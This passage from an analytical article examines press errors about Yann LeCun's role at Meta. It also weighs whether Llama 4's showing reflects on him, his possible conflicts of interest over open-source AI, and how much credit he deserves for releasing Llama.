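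| Point | Heikkilä | Landymore |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's response to ChatGPT | Meta's leaders bet on Llama, and Zuckerberg created a generative AI unit | Zuckerberg ordered LeCun to develop an LLM |
| Open release | LeCun insisted on it | LeCun made it his condition for agreeing to develop the model |
| Later pressure from Zuckerberg | On "the GenAI unit" | On "LeCun's unit" |

Heikkilä described no such order. The condition may come from another part of the interview, where LeCun recalled his condition for joining Facebook in 2013, which was that the new lab make its research public. If so, Landymore applied a condition about a research lab to a product from ten years later.

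The change to "LeCun's unit" also alters the meaning of a quotation that Landymore kept. LeCun complained that "we" had new ideas and that "they" were only going for what was safe. In Heikkilä's article, "they" are the people in GenAI. Landymore's version mentions no other unit that "they" could refer to, so LeCun seems to be complaining about his own staff.

Windows Central then repeated the error in *Former Chief AI Scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang "young and inexperienced"*. Kevin Okemwa wrote that Zuckerberg "ordered LeCun develop Meta's own LLM", omitting the same "to" as Landymore, and that Zuckerberg put pressure on "his division", meaning LeCun's. Okemwa cited the *Financial Times* interview, but the shared slip makes it almost certain that the sentence came from Futurism, so the agreement between the two sites doesn't independently confirm the claim.

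The interview itself wasn't especially confusing. The Decoder summarised it without mixing up the teams.

### Judging LeCun by Llama 4

Online commenters sometimes rely on this mistake to argue that LeCun failed in the LLM race and that his opinions about the future of AI therefore deserve less respect. They point out that other organisations built better open models for less money. The argument would be reasonable if LeCun had run Llama, because he would have fallen behind smaller rivals despite having Meta's money and computers.

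Llama 4 counts against LeCun's judgement only if he managed the project or made technical decisions on it, and he did neither. According to a press report quoted by ARPU, a business newsletter, he had given up managing FAIR years earlier for "a role as an individual contributor doing long-term research". Anyone who counts Llama 4 against his judgement should also count Llama 3 in its favour, and nobody seems to do that. By the middle of 2024, according to Goldman, the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks. LeCun had the same title then and the same low opinion of LLMs as a route to human-level intelligence.

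A smaller criticism of LeCun holds even though he didn't lead Llama. He celebrated the release of Llama 4 and, less than a year later, said its results had been fudged. He may not have known in April 2025 how the team had produced its scores, and announcing a model does not mean vouching for every number. Still, people trusted his announcements partly because of who he was, and he could have been more careful with that trust.

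LeCun's own research and forecasts are better tests of his scientific judgement. He told Fridman that he and colleagues at FAIR had spent about ten years trying to get systems to understand the world by predicting video in detail, and that the attempt had been essentially "a complete failure". He said video contains endless detail that nothing could predict, such as the texture of a carpet that the camera hasn't reached yet. His replacement is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It converts both a complete image or video and a damaged copy into abstract summaries, and learns to predict the first summary from the second, so it can ignore unpredictable detail. Whether JEPA works is a fair test of LeCun, and so is his forecast, which ARPU also quotes, that within three to five years "nobody in their right mind" would use LLMs of the present type. He was saying this in 2025,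 so it should be clear by about 2030 whether he was right.

### Calling LLMs a dead end while Meta built them

A related complaint is that LeCun was inconsistent. In AIM Research's *Yann LeCun Calls LLMs ‘Token Generators’ While Llama Hits a Billion Downloads*, Anshika Mathews contrasted his dismissal of LLMs at an Nvidia conference in March 2025 with Meta's announcement of a billion Llama downloads. Mathews called Meta's position contradictory because its chief AI scientist was dismissing a technology that the company was still investing in heavily.

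Mathews aimed this at Meta rather than at LeCun, and correctly named Al-Dahle as the head of GenAI. The charge against LeCun himself, that he built LLMs while telling everyone else they were a dead end, does depend on the mistake. Martindale came close to making this charge when he remarked that, "for the head of Meta's AI research", LeCun was highly critical of the AI Meta was developing. His criticism is much less odd coming from a researcher in one lab about a different group's approach.

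Someone who had built Llama could have held LeCun's view without contradiction. LeCun told Fridman that LLMs are "certainly useful" and that people can build an ecosystem of applications on them, but he denied that they lead to human-level intelligence. An engineer can likewise improve petrol engines while believing that electric motors will replace them, and a company can sell petrol engines while researching electric motors.

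LeCun's forecast that LLMs had only three to five years left fits awkwardly with his cheering each Llama release. If he was right, Meta was spending enormous sums on something with a short life. He could answer that a product may pay for itself in that time. The billion downloads don't show whether the forecast was right, because they measure what people wanted in 2025.

Whether LLMs can reach human-level intelligence depends on evidence about LLMs in general, and LeCun's argument doesn't rely on his position at Meta. In the Fridman interview, he estimated that a large model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from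 observing the world and that text alone cannot supply it. Fridman objected that language is highly compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision. This is a good objection because counting bytes does not measure how much a system can learn from them.

LeCun also said in that interview that LLMs "can't really reason". In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is strong evidence against LeCun's claim about reasoning. It has less bearing on his claim that LLMs don't understand the physical world, which experiments with robots and video would test more directly.

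### Whether his scepticism held Llama back

LeCun could have harmed Llama without running it. An influential sceptic can discourage recruits, talk executives out of spending money, or steer a lab's best people towards other problems. An unsigned web profile, *Meta's AI Contrarian and the Open-Source Crusade*, argues that if LeCun is wrong about LLMs, he will have influenced Meta's research "away from the approach that worked". No better-sourced version of the argument seems to exist. Correcting the mistake about his job doesn't refute the argument, so it needs evidence of its own.

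This argument has a little support. In 2024 LeCun publicly advised young developers not to work on LLMs, telling them "there's nothing you can bring to the table", according to Tom's Hardware. A chief scientist who says this may attract few people who want to build LLMs. Fortune reported that more than half of the Llama 1 authors left Meta within months of publishing their paper. If some left because FAIR undervalued their work, LeCun's attitude might have been one of the reasons.

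However, former employees told the magazine that FAIR had been "dying a slow death" because Meta favoured commercially focused AI teams over long-term research. On that account, LLM products were crowding out LeCun's kind of work, which is nearly the opposite of the charge. The Llama 1 researchers also had plenty of outside reasons to leave in 2023, when investors were eager to fund anyone who had built a good language model.

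Meta invested heavily in LLMs despite LeCun's doubts about them. FAIR built both Galactica and Llama 1 while he was its chief scientist. Zuckerberg set up GenAI within days of Llama 1's release, and Al-Dahle told Goldman that his instructions were "Develop state-of-the-art models; put them in product at record speed." By late 2024 Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, a cluster that Zuckerberg called bigger than any he had seen reported elsewhere. So a shortage of computing power caused by LeCun's doubts is unlikely to explain Llama 4's disappointing performance.

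LeCun might have influenced Llama less directly, through FAIR's priorities. Pineau told Goldman that FAIR's research often reached Meta's products within a few months, which suggests that the lab was less isolated than LeCun later said. If its priorities affected what research GenAI could draw on, a lab more committed to language models might have given Llama better ideas. To show that LeCun held Llama back in this way, someone would need to identify a project that FAIR turned down, or a researcher who left, because of his views, and then explain how that made Llama worse. Nobody seems to have done so publicly.

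### Whether his views served Meta

The suspicion that LeCun's opinions suited his employer is better supported, because it requires only that he worked for Meta and publicly argued for things that helped it. In December 2023 he told *Wired* that a few companies on the US West Coast should not control the AI systems people rely on. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* reminded readers that he worked for Meta, a big West Coast company with its own LLM.

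Meta did gain from openness. According to TIME, Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, and that Meta could then add other people's improvements to its products more easily. That July he wrote that giving Llama away didn't undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. Free Llama models would also make it harder for Meta's competitors to charge for theirs.

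LeCun's position on AI risk was also convenient for Meta. He has called the idea that AI threatens human existence "preposterous". In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to criticise the release of Llama 1 and warn of its misuse for fraud and malware, so Meta had reason to want the public less worried. During an argument later that year over whether technology companies were exaggerating the danger, LeCun wrote that "at least *one* Big Tech company" was open-sourcing its models and not lying about existential risk, as VentureBeat reported. He meant Meta, his employer, so it's hard to call the remark disinterested.

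LeCun can't reasonably object to this kind of argument, since he uses it himself. According to Fortune, he said of warnings about mass unemployment in 2026, "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful.

LeCun's defence is that he holds these views for his own reasons. He told Fridman that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". According to Perrigo, Zuckerberg saw openness as good business, while LeCun considered it a moral necessity. The timing supports him. Goldman reports that when he and Zuckerberg first discussed the job in 2013, almost ten years before Llama, LeCun's first question was whether Facebook would open-source its work.

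He also kept his views after he left Meta. At VivaTech in June 2026, when Meta had become much more closed, he accused Anthropic of lobbying to make open source effectively illegal. He compared people who would restrict AI on safety grounds to those who had resisted the printing press, and said they had the attitude of "a medieval obscurantist", according to French Tech Journal. While at Meta, he had been willing to annoy the company by calling LLMs a dead end. He told Heikkilä that many people there would have liked him to stop.

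This is good evidence that he didn't hold his opinions because Meta paid him, but it doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest. Meta may have given him a prominent platform partly because it liked what he would say about openness, and a sincere employee can still talk more about the beliefs that suit his employer. He also has new interests now. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 he was still calling LLMs a dead end, which is also the sales pitch for AMI Labs. It makes sense to check his claims about risk more carefully than a neutral expert's, but his motives can't show whether an open model makes a cyberattack easier, or whether people could keep control of a system more intelligent than they are.

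### How much credit he deserves

Admirers of LeCun make the opposite mistake from the critics of Llama 4. Perrigo's profile in TIME, published when the magazine gave LeCun one of its Impact Awards in 2024, says that Meta's AI division had opened its most capable models "under his spiritual leadership". The phrase is vague enough to be true of his support for open-source AI, but a hurried reader might think it means he led the work on the models. NYU's notice, *Time100 Impact Awards*, is more exact and gives the reason for the award as "his advocacy of open source AI".

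LeCun has a good claim to some of the credit for releasing Llama 2, and Goldman's article strengthens it. The article appeared in November 2024, before Llama 4 gave him a reason to distance himself from the models, and its account broadly matches the one he gave at VivaTech. Al-Dahle told Goldman that Zuckerberg had consulted people who were for, against and undecided. That confirms there was real disagreement about the release, although Al-Dahle didn't describe LeCun's part in it.

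Goldman also reports that opponents asked how Meta would make money from a model once customers were used to getting it free, and what its legal position would be if somebody used it for hacking. LeCun and Pineau answered that outside developers would improve an open model faster and more cheaply, which would help Meta catch up with its rivals. So the winning case was partly commercial, though LeCun also had moral reasons.

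LeCun has to share the credit with developers as well as with Pineau, Bosworth and Zuckerberg. Llama 1 leaked online within weeks of its limited release, and developers liked it so much that they wrote to Meta's leaders asking for an open version. LeCun says those requests led to the weekly debates. Zuckerberg, whose company had long relied on open-source software, might have chosen an open release without LeCun.

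Anyone who takes credit for releasing Llama must also accept some responsibility for how people used it. By November 2024, users had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. That month, Reuters reported that China's army had built AI tools for military use on an early version of Llama. People who praise LeCun for the downloads should be ready to discuss the military tools too, though neither means he helped build the models.
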